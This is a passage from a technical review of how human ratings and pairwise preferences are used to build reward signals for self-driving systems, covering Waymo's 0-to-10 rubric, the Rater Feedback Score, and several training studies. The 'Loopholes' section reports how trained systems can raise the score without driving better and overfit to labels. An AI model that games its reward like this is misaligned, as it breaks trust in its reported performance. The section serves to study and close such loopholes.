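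Participants rated their overall workload at 2.05 and their mental effort at 2.29 on a 1-to-7 questionnaire, both low. At most five of the eight participants answered it, because the researchers added it after the first three had finished. The study didn't collect pairwise preferences, so it doesn't show whether rating clips is less work than choosing between them.

### When a labeller's standard moves

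A labeller who has watched an hour of good driving may give a 6 to a drive that would have earned a 7 at the start. This shift can damage all of these single-rating methods, but it matters little in pairwise comparisons because the labeller judges both clips at the same time.

For the 2016 regression, the effect depends on which clips come late. If early and late clips are alike, the missing point acts mostly as noise. But in online training, the late clips come from a more skilled program. If that program also keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, longer distances will get harsher scores, and the regression will undervalue keeping that distance.

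The boundaries in White and colleagues' method adjust to a labeller who is strict throughout, but the same boundaries apply to all the ratings. If a labeller grows stricter and rates a late drive neutral that they would earlier have rated good, training moves its return towards those of the early neutral drives, which were worse. White and colleagues list fatigue and inconsistent ratings as an open problem.

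When pairs are made from scores, a shift in the labeller's standards affects only the pairs that span it. If a labeller becomes one point stricter halfway through 100 clips, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs contain one early and one late clip, and the order reverses only in those where the late clip was better by less than a point. The softened labels of Liu and colleagues help little, since scores half a point apart in the wrong order still give the worse clip a label of 0.92. Their rating interface helps more, because it shows four earlier clips with their scores beside the new one and lets the labeller correct the old scores. The earlier clips are chosen because they resemble the new one or have a similar predicted return.

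R4 is unaffected if a labeller starts leaving wider gaps between ratings, or otherwise uses the scale differently, as long as the order of the clips stays the same. It still fails when the labeller puts a later clip in a lower class than an earlier clip that was worse. In the online experiments, classes could merge or multiply during training, which Kharyal and colleagues compare to "response shift", a term from health research for a change in people's internal standards. But the simulated labeller merged classes along existing boundaries, so the old ratings stayed valid. A person may grow stricter without signalling the change, so their old and new ratings may not be comparable.

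R4 could reduce the problem by drawing each set of clips from the same part of a session, though this would leave fewer combinations to learn from. None of these papers tried this or measured test–retest agreement, so they don't show how much labellers' standards change.

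## Waymo's 0-to-10 scores and the rubric behind them

Waymo's dataset supplies the driving ratings that the experiments in the previous section lacked. Its labellers scored trajectories from 0 to 10 using a written rubric. *WOD-E2E* describes the rubric and a formula, the Rater Feedback Score, that uses the labellers' scores to grade new trajectories. Other researchers soon used that formula as a reward.

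### From driving logs to three scored trajectories

The dataset contains 4,021 short segments of real driving, filmed by eight cameras. Waymo wanted rare events, such as a fallen scooter or a flock of birds on the road. An automatic search of one set of logs, covering 6.4 million miles, picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and people kept about 30% of what it found.

For each segment, a labeller watches the whole video, works out what the car has to respond to, and picks the critical moment, which is the earliest frame in which the event is visible. The labeller also writes down why they chose that frame. The instructions also ask for a frame in which the car has already started to respond, for example by braking. These can be different frames, and the choice can affect the scores because a trajectory that starts half a second later has less time to react.

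A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds. A program groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and samples a varied set from the groups, usually fewer than 12. The labeller picks three of these. One must show good driving, and the other two should differ from it and may be worse.

The labeller then scores all three trajectories. A viewing tool shows them in the scene with the map, the camera images and the other road users. The labeller can move forward in time to see where the other road users went, so they know more than a driver could have known. A trajectory that passes a parked van at speed may look fine because nobody stepped out from behind it. The other road users also follow their recorded paths, regardless of which trajectory is being scored.

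Waymo has published the scores for only one part of the dataset, according to Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page.

| Part of the dataset | Segments | Public scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,037 | None |
| Validation | 479 | Three trajectories at one moment in each segment |
| Test | 1,505 | None; Waymo keeps them to grade submissions |

That makes 1,437 public scores. The trajectories are also useful without the scores. *Language2Drive* (2026) formed 609 pairs of trajectories from 203 scenes and found that 441 allowed two distinct English instructions. It used such pairs to test whether driving models follow instructions.

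### Ten points, minus deductions

Every trajectory starts with 10 points, and the labeller takes points off for faults.

| Criterion | What counts as a fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision, a near miss or another unsafe condition | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law, including the rules around emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Needless, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
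| Efficiency | Hesitation, needless lane changes or overreacting to distant road users | 1 |

The deductions add up. If a trajectory has several faults at once, labellers may take off more points at their own discretion.

The scores in these examples are calculated from the published rule, not reported by Waymo. Suppose a trajectory passes too close to a cyclist, crosses a solid line and then hesitates. These are a safety fault, a legal fault and an efficiency fault, so it scores 10 − 2 − 2 − 1 = 5. A trajectory whose only fault is passing too close to the cyclist scores 8. *WOD-E2E* treats 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory, so if the rule is read literally, the second trajectory counts as safe despite its safety fault.

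The rule also deducts the same 2 points for a near miss as for a collision. A labeller can score the collision lower only by using discretion, and the wording allows extra deductions for combined faults, not for a single severe one. In practice, a labeller would probably find a second fault in a collision, such as reacting too late, or deduct more points anyway. But two labellers who agree on every fault could still give very different scores if one deducts one extra point and the other four. The lowest scores also depend on discretion, because one fault under each of the five criteria still leaves 2 points.

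*WOD-E2E*, its supplement and Waymo's web pages on the dataset and its challenge don't state how many people scored each trajectory, how closely they agreed, or whether they would give the same scores again later. In the score distribution that *WOD-E2E* reports, the best of the three trajectories never scored below 6, while the worst often did. This gap is partly due to the instructions, which told labellers to include one good trajectory.

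### What separates a 7 from an 8

Song and colleagues, who built the DriveCritic pairs, objected in 2025 that nobody could tell how a 7 differed from an 8 because Waymo had no public rubric. The rubric has since been published, which partly resolves the objection. If a trajectory has at most one fault per criterion and no discretionary deductions, a 7 means one major fault (2 points deducted) and one minor fault (1 point deducted). An 8 means one major fault or two minor ones.

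Very different drives can therefore get the same score. A car that narrowly misses a pedestrian gets an 8, and so does a car that brakes for no reason and then hesitates, though most people would rather ride in the second car. A reward function that fits these scores would give both drives the same reward, even if the labellers applied the rubric consistently.

Waymo's description of the public labels mentions only the trajectories and their scores, not the faults that lowered the scores. A researcher who sees an 8 can't tell whether the points were deducted for a near miss or for two minor faults. If Waymo published the individual deductions, researchers could tell these cases apart and choose their own weights for the five criteria.

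### The Rater Feedback Score

A driving system taking Waymo's test receives camera images, the car's recent movement and a direction (left, right or straight on). It then plans where the car will be over the next five seconds. No labeller has seen this plan, so the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares it with the three trajectories that a labeller did score. For each of them, at 3 seconds and again at 5 seconds, the formula gives

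$$r = s\times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)},\qquad d=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Here s is the labeller's score. The two Δs are the plan's distances from the scored trajectory, lengthwise and sideways, and the two τs are the distances Waymo allows. A plan within both limits is inside the "trust region" and gets the full s.

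| Time | Allowed sideways | Allowed ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

These limits apply if the scored trajectory starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster. They shrink at lower speeds and are half as large below 1.4 metres per second.

The RFS takes the highest of the three results at each of the two times and averages those two values. If the average is below 4, the score is normally raised to 4. Waymo then averages the scores within each of 11 scenario types, such as construction zones and cyclists, and averages the 11 results.

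Suppose a plan is near a trajectory that scored 8 and far from the other two. If its error is 1.2 times the limit at both times, it gets 8 × 0.1^0.2 = 5.05. At 1.5 times the limit it gets 2.53, which is raised to the floor of 4. For a fast car at 3 seconds, those are sideways errors of 1.2 and 1.5 metres. The score stays at 8 up to an error of 1 metre, then falls to 4 at 1.3 metres.

A plan can also match different trajectories at the two times. If at 3 seconds it is close to a trajectory scored 10, and at 5 seconds it is close to one scored 6, its RFS is 8, although no labeller judged that combination.

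Waymo's descriptions of the formula differ on how to choose among the three results. *WOD-E2E* takes the highest, whereas Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, uses the result for the trajectory closest to the plan. If a plan lies in the trust regions of trajectories rated 8 and 5 but is closer to the one rated 5, it gets 8 under *WOD-E2E* and 5 under the challenge page.

The other difference is when the floor applies. *WOD-E2E* describes it as applying to every plan, but the challenge page applies it only to plans outside the trust regions. *SimWAM* (2026) and *SUV* (2026) specify that the floor doesn't apply if a plan stays within the trust region of one scored trajectory at both times. Under that rule, a plan that copies a trajectory scored 2 gets 2, while a plan that resembles none of the three gets the floor score of 4. In one of Waymo's own examples, a plan gets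 4 for turning right when all three scored trajectories turn left.

### How well the score reflects the driving

The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports a test of the RFS in Waymax, a driving simulator. The car followed trajectories with known scores while other road users reacted to it. Waymo then measured collisions, progress, leaving the road and similar outcomes. These are called closed-loop measures because the car's actions affect what happens next. The trajectory with the best RFS was also the best by these measures 82% of the time. The figure was 51% for average displacement error (ADE), the usual measure of how far a plan is from a single reference drive.

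The result supports the labellers' judgement more than it supports the formula. The car seems to have followed the same trajectories the labellers had scored, so the test didn't check what happens when a new plan only comes close to one of them. With three candidates per scene, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and labellers had deliberately picked one good trajectory and two different ones, which should make the best easier to find. The supplement doesn't give the number of scenes or explain how the closed-loop measures were combined into one ranking. It also argues that rule-based scores wrongly penalise a car for leaving the road to avoid a crash, yet leaving the road is one of its closed-loop measures, so the labellers may have been right in some of the remaining 18% of cases.

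*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) shows dangerous plans that scored a perfect 10. One fails to yield to a cyclist, although the car in the recorded drive clearly did. The plan matches a scored trajectory that doesn't yield either, so the error is in the labeller's 10. Another plan heads for the edge of the road, and the paper attributes its score to the formula's reliance on distance, which can fail on sharp curves. The paper chose these cases to show that the RFS can fail, so we can't infer from them how often it does.

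The wide lengthwise limits make some mistakes of this kind easy. Suppose a scored trajectory brakes from 40 km/h and stops just before a pedestrian crossing. A plan that stops 7 metres further on, in the middle of the crossing, is within the limit at 5 seconds and can get full marks. Waymo sets the limits this wide because depth is hard to estimate from camera images.

### Poutine: using the score as a reward

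In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) trained a driving system of the same name directly on the RFS. Poutine is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, in this case the car's future positions. It first learned to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of driving from Waymo's dataset. Rowe and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning on Waymo's 479 labelled validation scenes.

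They used a method called GRPO. As in TrajHF, the system produces eight plans for a scene, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Here a plan's reward R is its RFS, plus a reward for writing the answer in the right format. How strongly training favours a plan depends on its advantage, A:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If four plans score 8, two score 5 and two score 4, the average is 6.25. The advantage A is about +1.0 for the plans that score 8, −0.7 for those that score 5 and −1.3 for those that score 4.

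Rowe and colleagues computed Poutine's reward with a fixed formula that looks up three scored trajectories, instead of fitting a reward model. A fitted reward function, such as T-REX's, can score drives in situations that no labeller has seen, but the formula works only in scenes where someone has scored trajectories. The formula avoids the errors of a badly fitted model, but it passes labelling mistakes straight into training. If a labeller generously gives a near miss an 8, the formula uses that 8 as it stands, whereas a fitted model might partly correct it after learning from hundreds of scenes that near misses are bad.

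GRPO removes some of the effect of strict and lenient labellers because it compares plans only within a scene, but the floor of 4 leaves some of that effect in place. Suppose a lenient labeller scores three trajectories 9, 7 and 5, and a strict one scores them 7, 5 and 3. They agree on the order and the gaps. A plan that copies the worst trajectory earns 5 under the lenient scores and, with the exact rule for the floor, 3 under the strict ones. A plan unlike all three earns 4 in both cases, so the two-point difference in strictness changes which of these plans the system learns to prefer.

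Poutine won the 2025 challenge on score, with an RFS of 7.986 on the test set. Reinforcement learning with the labels added less than 0.1 to its earlier score of 7.91. Most of the improvement came from imitation. On the validation set, the underlying language model scored 5.59 before it had learned from any driving and 8.12 after imitation, while the recorded drives scored 8.13. Rowe and colleagues call these drives expert trajectories, though Waymo's dataset page says they are an unlabelled mixture of human and autonomous driving.

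*WOD-E2E* concludes that reinforcement learning works better with the RFS as the reward than with ADE. It cites the fact that Poutine gained more than AutoVLA, which trained on ADE and reached 7.556. But Poutine had already reached 7.91 before reinforcement learning, and the two systems learned from different driving data, so most of the gap between their scores must have another cause.

### Loopholes and a few hundred scenes

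Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, point out two ways a system can raise its RFS without driving better. The formula checks only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan can stray in between. It also takes the highest of three results, so a system can learn to match whichever well-scored trajectory is easiest to copy in its training scenes.

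They closed both loopholes in the reward that they used for training, and kept the standard RFS for testing. Their reward checks the plan at every second from 1 to 5. At each check it replaces the highest result with a weighted sum:

$$\tilde R=\sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\,y_p\,d_p$$

Here y is a trajectory's score, and d is 1 inside its trust region and falls towards 0 outside. In this formula τ is a setting, not a distance, and a larger τ puts more weight on the highest-scored trajectory. With two trajectories scored 10 and 6 and a τ of 0.5, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A plan that matches only the first gets a reward of 8.8, and one that matches only the second gets 0.7. Under the standard formula those plans would get 10 and 6, so the new reward gives the system much less incentive to match only the lower-scored trajectory.

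Another problem was that driving systems often produce nearly identical plans for a scene. If all of them get an 8, none is above average and the system learns nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore made their system, DIAL, produce two plans for each of eight intentions, such as turning left, changing lanes or braking.

They trained on 338 labelled scenes and tested on another 100. They also retrained four other systems with the RFS as the reward.

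| System | Gain in RFS on the 100 held-out scenes | Gain in RFS on all 438 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL | +0.52 | +1.26 |
| ReCogDrive | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| Curious-VLA | +0.15 | +1.33 |
| WAM-Flow | +0.09 | +0.35 |
| AutoVLA | +0.04 | −0.03 |

The right-hand column includes the training scenes. Curious-VLA gained 1.33 there and only 0.15 on held-out scenes, so it mostly learned what scored well in particular scenes. DIAL also gained more than twice as much on the full set as on the held-out scenes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that training on a reward can overfit to a metric's thresholds. With a few hundred labelled scenes, a system can also overfit to individual labels. AutoVLA gained almost nothing with the RFS as its reward, which is another reason to doubt that the choice of reward explains Poutine's lead over it.

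DIAL scored 8.21 on the 100 held-out scenes, up from about 7.7. The 8.21 is probably a little high, because Lu and colleagues used the same scenes to choose which saved version of the system to report.

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, used only 120 labelled scenes to train a small controller for Alpamayo 1.5, a large driving model that they left unchanged. The model writes out its reasoning before it plans, and the controller sets how strongly that reasoning affects the plan at each of ten planning steps. To collect training data, they tried different strengths at each step and recorded the RFS of the finished plan. On 358 other scenes, the controller raised the RFS from 8.24 to 8.30.

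The system scored 8.135 on Waymo's test set. The best result Seo and Joa found in earlier papers was 8.079, for DriveMA-4B. The missing agreement figure matters more when differences are this small. If each scene's score had an independent error of about one point, the average over 1,505 test scenes would typically be off by about 0.03, and the average over 100 held-out scenes by 0.1. Some of that error cancels when two systems are scored against the same labels.

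### VL-DPO: pairs from labellers and pairs from Gemini

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, trained on pairwise preferences instead of using the RFS as a reward. Their driving model proposes 12 trajectories for a scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's vision-language model, receives camera images and overhead drawings of the trajectories, answers a series of questions about the scene and its risks, and picks one trajectory as the best. Pairing its choice with each of the others gives 11 preferences, two of which are wrong if the chosen trajectory is actually the third-best.

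The driving model learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward function. For each pair, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

Here w is the preferred trajectory, l is the other one, π is the probability the model assigns to a trajectory, and π_ref is that probability before this training. The function σ converts the difference into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the return. If β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred trajectory and halved that of the other, the difference is 1.39, the predicted probability of the observed preference is 80%, and the loss is 0.22.

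| Training | RFS | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO with Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the highest-scored trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then DPO with labellers' pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then DPO with Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Gemini's pairs gave the higher RFS, while the labellers' pairs kept the plans closer to the best-scored trajectory. Xu and colleagues suggest that the labellers' data gave a lower RFS because it offers only three pairs per scene and can be noisy, but they don't measure the noise. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of who judged the pairs, because Gemini supplied 11 pairs per scene and compared the model's own proposals, whereas the labellers compared trajectories from Waymo's sampling process. A fairer test would have Gemini and the labellers judge the same three trajectories.

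Gemini's choices scored only slightly higher on RFS than those of simple rules that need no judge. The trajectories it picked averaged 7.297, compared with 7.228 for the model's most likely trajectory and 7.293 for the most central of the 12. Xu and colleagues point out that RFS can miss improvements inside a trust region, and Gemini's choices did have a lower ADE than the most likely trajectories, at 2.95 metres compared with 3.19.

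Even the best result depends on human scores. Imitating the labellers' favourite trajectory raised the RFS by 0.55, and Gemini's pairs added another 0.32. According to the paper, every example in the dataset has three scored trajectories, but Waymo has released scores only for the validation set. Xu and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, may therefore have trained on scores that outside researchers can't get. Their model also started from Waymo's private driving data and used its private maps and tracking, and they say its scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

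## Scores and choices tested on the same items, and the length of the scale

A fair comparison of scores and choices requires people to judge the same items in both formats. Researchers have run such tests on paintings, chatbot replies, translations and videos of robots, but none of them used driving clips. The results may not apply to driving, because drives take longer to judge than paintings and can contain a danger that lasts only a moment.

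### Chinese paintings, scored and then compared

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings. There were three categories of 50 paintings, each with its own panel of five experts. Each expert first scored the 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, each expert compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs and picked the better painting, or a tie, on each quality.

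Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking. They used Elo, which ranks chess players from their results, for the choices. They also converted the scores into pairs to compare individual judgements in the two formats.

| Measure | Choices | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of an expert's ranking with the panel's consensus | 0.777 to 0.923 | 0.714 to 0.870 |
| Average correlation between two experts' rankings (Spearman) | 0.739 | 0.621 |
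| Average correlation between two experts' rankings (Kendall) | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Pairs on which all five experts gave the same answer | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa (like Cohen's kappa, for more than two people) | 0.373 | 0.306 |

Choices did better on every line, though by very little on the Kendall correlation.

The experts used the scale very differently, even though they had a written description of each score and could look at reference paintings at any time. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the extreme scores, 1 and 5, made up 10% of one expert's answers and 81% of another's.

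An expert's strictness doesn't change the order of their scores, so it can't explain why the rankings from scores agreed less. Ties explain some of it. Fifty scores on five levels leave at least 225 of the 1,225 pairs tied, or 18%. An expert who gives 40 of the 50 paintings a 1 or a 5 ties at least 392 pairs, or 32%. If a second expert gives different scores to two paintings that the first tied, the converted scores count as a disagreement, even though both experts might have chosen the same painting in a side-by-side comparison.

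The design also favoured choices. The experts always made them after scoring, when they already knew the paintings. Choices also supplied far more data, since each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons but got only one score per quality. Choices still have higher kappa figures, which avoid this second problem because they compare answers about one pair at a time.

The choices provided more data but took about 108 hours in total, while the scores took about 7. One expert's choices gave a ranking that correlated 0.860 with the full panel's, compared with 0.791 for one expert's scores. But three experts' combined scores reached 0.910 and took about an hour and a half in total, whereas one expert needed over seven hours to make the choices. This comparison favors the three scorers because they make up most of the panel they are compared with. Even so, someone with a fixed number of expert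 hours might get a steadier ranking from several people's scores than from one person's choices.

### What the scores added

A choice shows which of two paintings is better, but not whether either is good. No one compared a landscape with a painting of flowers, so the choices can't put the three categories on one scale.

The scores filled both gaps. For each category and quality, Zhao and colleagues picked up to six "anchor" paintings, two each at scores of 2, 3 and 4, on which the experts' scores differed least. They then estimated a hidden value q for every painting from the choices, while pulling the anchors towards their agreed scores. A final formula turned the hidden values into scores:

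$$\hat s = 1+\frac{4}{1+e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

The numbers a and b come from the anchors. If a is 1 and b is 0, a hidden value of 0 becomes a score of 3, a value of 1 becomes 3.9 and a value of 5 becomes 4.97, so no painting can score outside the 1-to-5 scale.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the hidden values by two methods, whose scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without. The order of the paintings depended much less on the anchors.

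Driving data has the same gap. If three drives all run a red light, a labeller can still choose the best of them, but a reward function trained on that choice gets no information about whether the chosen drive was acceptable. A few clips that labellers score alike could mark the acceptable level in each type of scenario, so nobody would have to score the whole dataset.

### Chatbot replies: how often the formats contradict each other

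An older study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found a much larger mismatch. It collected scores from 1 to 7 and choices for the same 500 pairs of chatbot replies, and reported that the two disagreed on about 60% of the pairs, though most of those disagreements involved a tie.

| What the scores and the choice implied | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same answer, including a tie in both | 40.6% |
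| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Outright contradictions therefore make up 14% of all pairs, but about a third of the pairs for which both formats produced a winner.

Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between the scores and choices in the table is 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so changing the format made about as much difference as changing the labeller.

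The format can also change what people pay attention to. In one example, people choosing between two replies preferred a dense one to a dull one, while people scoring them marked the dense reply down for not following the instructions. In a case from the paper's abstract, by contrast, people gave denser replies higher scores but chose between replies based on accuracy. Replies that got conflicting labels tended to be close in quality.

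Bansal and colleagues then tested how each format affects a reward model. They trained one model on scores and another on choices, using only labels from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had each model pick the best of 64 replies. People judged the picks against replies from a reference system. When the judges made choices, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's 39.2%, compared with 33.9% for a random reply. When the judges gave scores, the choice-trained model improved on the random reply by 4.3 points and the score-trained model by 5.0.

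So the choice-trained model was clearly better only when the test also used choices. A driving study that trains on choices and then asks people to choose between the resulting drives could have the same bias. Counting collisions or hard stops as well would add a measure that doesn't depend on either format.

### Translations, and why the findings differ

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reported the best agreement for scores. Sixteen students scored 800 German-to-English translations on a 1-to-5 scale, and 14 others chose between the same translations in 400 pairs. Some items appeared twice to test whether people repeated their answers.

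| Format | Agreement between raters (alpha) | Agreement with one's own earlier answer (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, as given | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Scores, standardised for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |

In the comparisons between raters, only the difference between raw and standardised scores is statistically significant. The study therefore supports standardising scores, but it doesn't establish that standardised scores are more reliable than choices. Raters repeated their own choices more consistently than their scores, though that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.16).

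Several differences between the two studies could explain why choices did better than scores for the paintings but not for the translations. Standardising scores raises alpha by removing differences in harshness between labellers, as in the example of the two labellers who differed by three points. The painting study compared rankings, which harshness does not affect, so standardising would not have helped there. The painting study also built each ranking from hundreds of choices, while alpha for the translations compares one answer at a time.

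Measured agreement also depends on how much the items vary. The scorers saw translations of many sentences, some much harder to translate than others, and alpha rises if everyone gives low scores to a garbled sentence. Choices between two translations of the same sentence don't raise alpha in this way. A driving study would have the same problem if it scored clips from both empty roads and busy junctions but only paired clips from the same scene. Scores could then show higher agreement than choices simply because labellers can tell an easy scene from a hard one.

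Agreement depended more on who did the judging than on the format. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight scorers who best repeated their own answers, alpha between raters rose to 0.51. Among the five most consistent choosers, it reached 0.39. The two groups had different cut-offs, so we can't tell from these figures which format is better, but dropping inconsistent scorers raised agreement far more than standardising the scores did.

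Kreutzer and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of label. A regression model trained on standardised scores ranked translations more accurately than a Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices, judged against how much editing each translation needed to match a reference. But the scoring task had 1,000 items and the choosing task 500, so the two models learned from different numbers of judgements.

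### Videos of robots

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used the closest material to driving clips, which was videos of robots handling objects. Its labels were scores from 1 to 5 for each video's progress on the task and choices of the better video in a pair. Most of the labels came from an AI model, GPT-5-mini, so they show how consistent one AI judge is, not how much people agree.

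In 20% of the pairs in the training data, which also covered answers to questions about the videos, the chosen item had the lower score. Wang and colleagues treated the choices as correct and changed the scores to remove these reversals. Suppose the choices rank four drives from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are reversed, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3, which leaves the two drives tied. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the choices are right, the new scores before rounding are at least as close to the true scores as the old ones were.

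Wang and colleagues trusted the choices because AI judges matched people better when choosing than when scoring. On 1,000 test examples, their own model's choices had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, and its scores had a correlation of 0.42. This result supports asking an AI judge for choices, but it is weak evidence about which format to use with people.

### The same choice three days later

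Agreement between labellers can't show whether one labeller would give the same answer again, and researchers often didn't check this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) pointed out that others had promoted learning from pairwise preferences for summaries and language models without evaluating the preferences' reliability.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this with chatbot replies. Participants compared two replies to a question they had once asked. One of the replies drew on personal information about them. They could call either reply "much" or "slightly" better, or say the two were about the same. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers.

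| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The Bradley–Terry model would predict the difference between strong and slight preferences, but with so few comparisons, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Some participants who didn't repeat their choice may have answered "about the same" the second time rather than reversing it.

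A repeat rate can be turned into a limit on how well any reward function can predict a person's answers. If someone picks their true favourite with probability p on each occasion, they give the same answer twice with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

A repeat rate of 68% gives a p of 0.8, so a reward function that always predicted each person's true favourite would match only 80% of single answers. The same calculation gives 85% for the strong preferences and 71% for the slight ones. The calculation assumes that all the pairs are equally hard and that nobody switches to a tie.

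The paper's own reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences. By the calculation above, it could improve by about 12 percentage points before reaching the limit set by people's inconsistency, even though its accuracy is already close to the 73.9% repeat rate.

The delay between the two judgements probably matters too. The painting experts made the same choice again on between 78% and 93% of repeated pairs, but a pair could reappear after as few as ten others, when an expert might still remember the first answer. Measuring how labellers' standards drift in a driving study would require a gap of days between judgements.

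### Five, ten or a hundred points

Anyone collecting scores from labellers has to decide how many points the scale should have. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant on eleven scales, which ranged from 2 to 101 points. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the same questionnaire again.

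The table sets their results beside the fewest ties that a labeller can produce on each scale.

| | 5 points | 10 points | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test–retest correlation | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with an overall rating of the place | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Fewest ties among 12 drives (66 pairs) | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Fewest ties among 100 drives (4,950 pairs) | 950 | 450 | 0 |

The test–retest correlations for these three scales don't differ significantly. The eight- and nine-point scales had the highest correlations, at 0.94, and were significantly more reliable than the 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four points had the lowest. Respondents liked the ten-point scale most.

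The correlations are high partly because respondents had visited different places, ranging from very poor to very good. A labeller scoring a dozen competent drives would see much smaller differences. A correlation also doesn't change if everyone scores one point lower in the second session, so it doesn't reveal this kind of drift, which damages regression on raw scores.

The number of ties follows from dividing the drives as evenly as possible among the levels. If n drives fill k levels with q in each and r left over, the smallest possible number of tied pairs is

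$$T=r\,\frac{(q+1)\,q}{2}+(k-r)\,\frac{q\,(q-1)}{2}$$

Twelve drives spread as evenly as possible over five levels form two groups of three and three groups of two. Each group of three has three tied pairs and each group of two has one, so there are 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9 tied pairs. With ten levels, at least two pairs are tied.

Real labellers don't spread their scores evenly, so they produce more ties. Someone who gives all 12 drives a 6, 7, 8 or 9 out of 10 ties at least 12 pairs, and so does someone who uses a 0-to-100 scale but only writes 60, 70, 80 or 90.

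A Bradley–Terry model and R4 learn nothing from a tied pair, though regression still uses both scores. But avoiding ties is useful only if the labeller can tell the drives apart. A labeller whose scores out of 100 have a typical error of 5 points will put two drives in the right order 92% of the time if one deserves 10 points more than the other, but only 66% of the time if it deserves 3 points more. In the 3-point case, the label carries less than a tenth of a bit of information. A longer scale replaces many ties with labels as weak as this.

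Coarse scales add their own error because the labeller has to round. The next table shows the two errors combined, assuming that drive quality is spread evenly over the scale. All figures are standard deviations in points out of 100.

| Scale | Error from rounding | Total if the labeller's own error is 5 | Total if the labeller's own error is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levels | 5.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
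| 10 levels | 2.9 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| 101 levels | 0.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Going from five levels to ten removes much of the rounding error, but going on to 101 helps a careful labeller only a little and an inconsistent one hardly at all, as with the slider's extra positions. This fits Preston and Colman's finding that reliability stops improving at around seven to ten points, and an older simulation in their review, in which agreement between raters rose up to seven points and then barely changed, even with 100 points.

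For driving, a scale of about ten levels therefore seems sensible when labellers score by overall impression. A finer scale may not help when they follow a written rubric. Waymo's rubric, for example, deducts whole points from 10, so labellers who follow it would gain nothing from a 100-point scale. Scores on a scale of any length still need correcting for strict and lenient labellers.

### Does more agreement give a better reward model?

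Unreliable labels can make learning fail even when there are many of them. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to improve the translation of product titles with 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from users of a shopping site. It failed, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were to blame. With students' ratings of only 800 translations, the 2018 system improved by more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects differed in much more than the reliability of their ratings.

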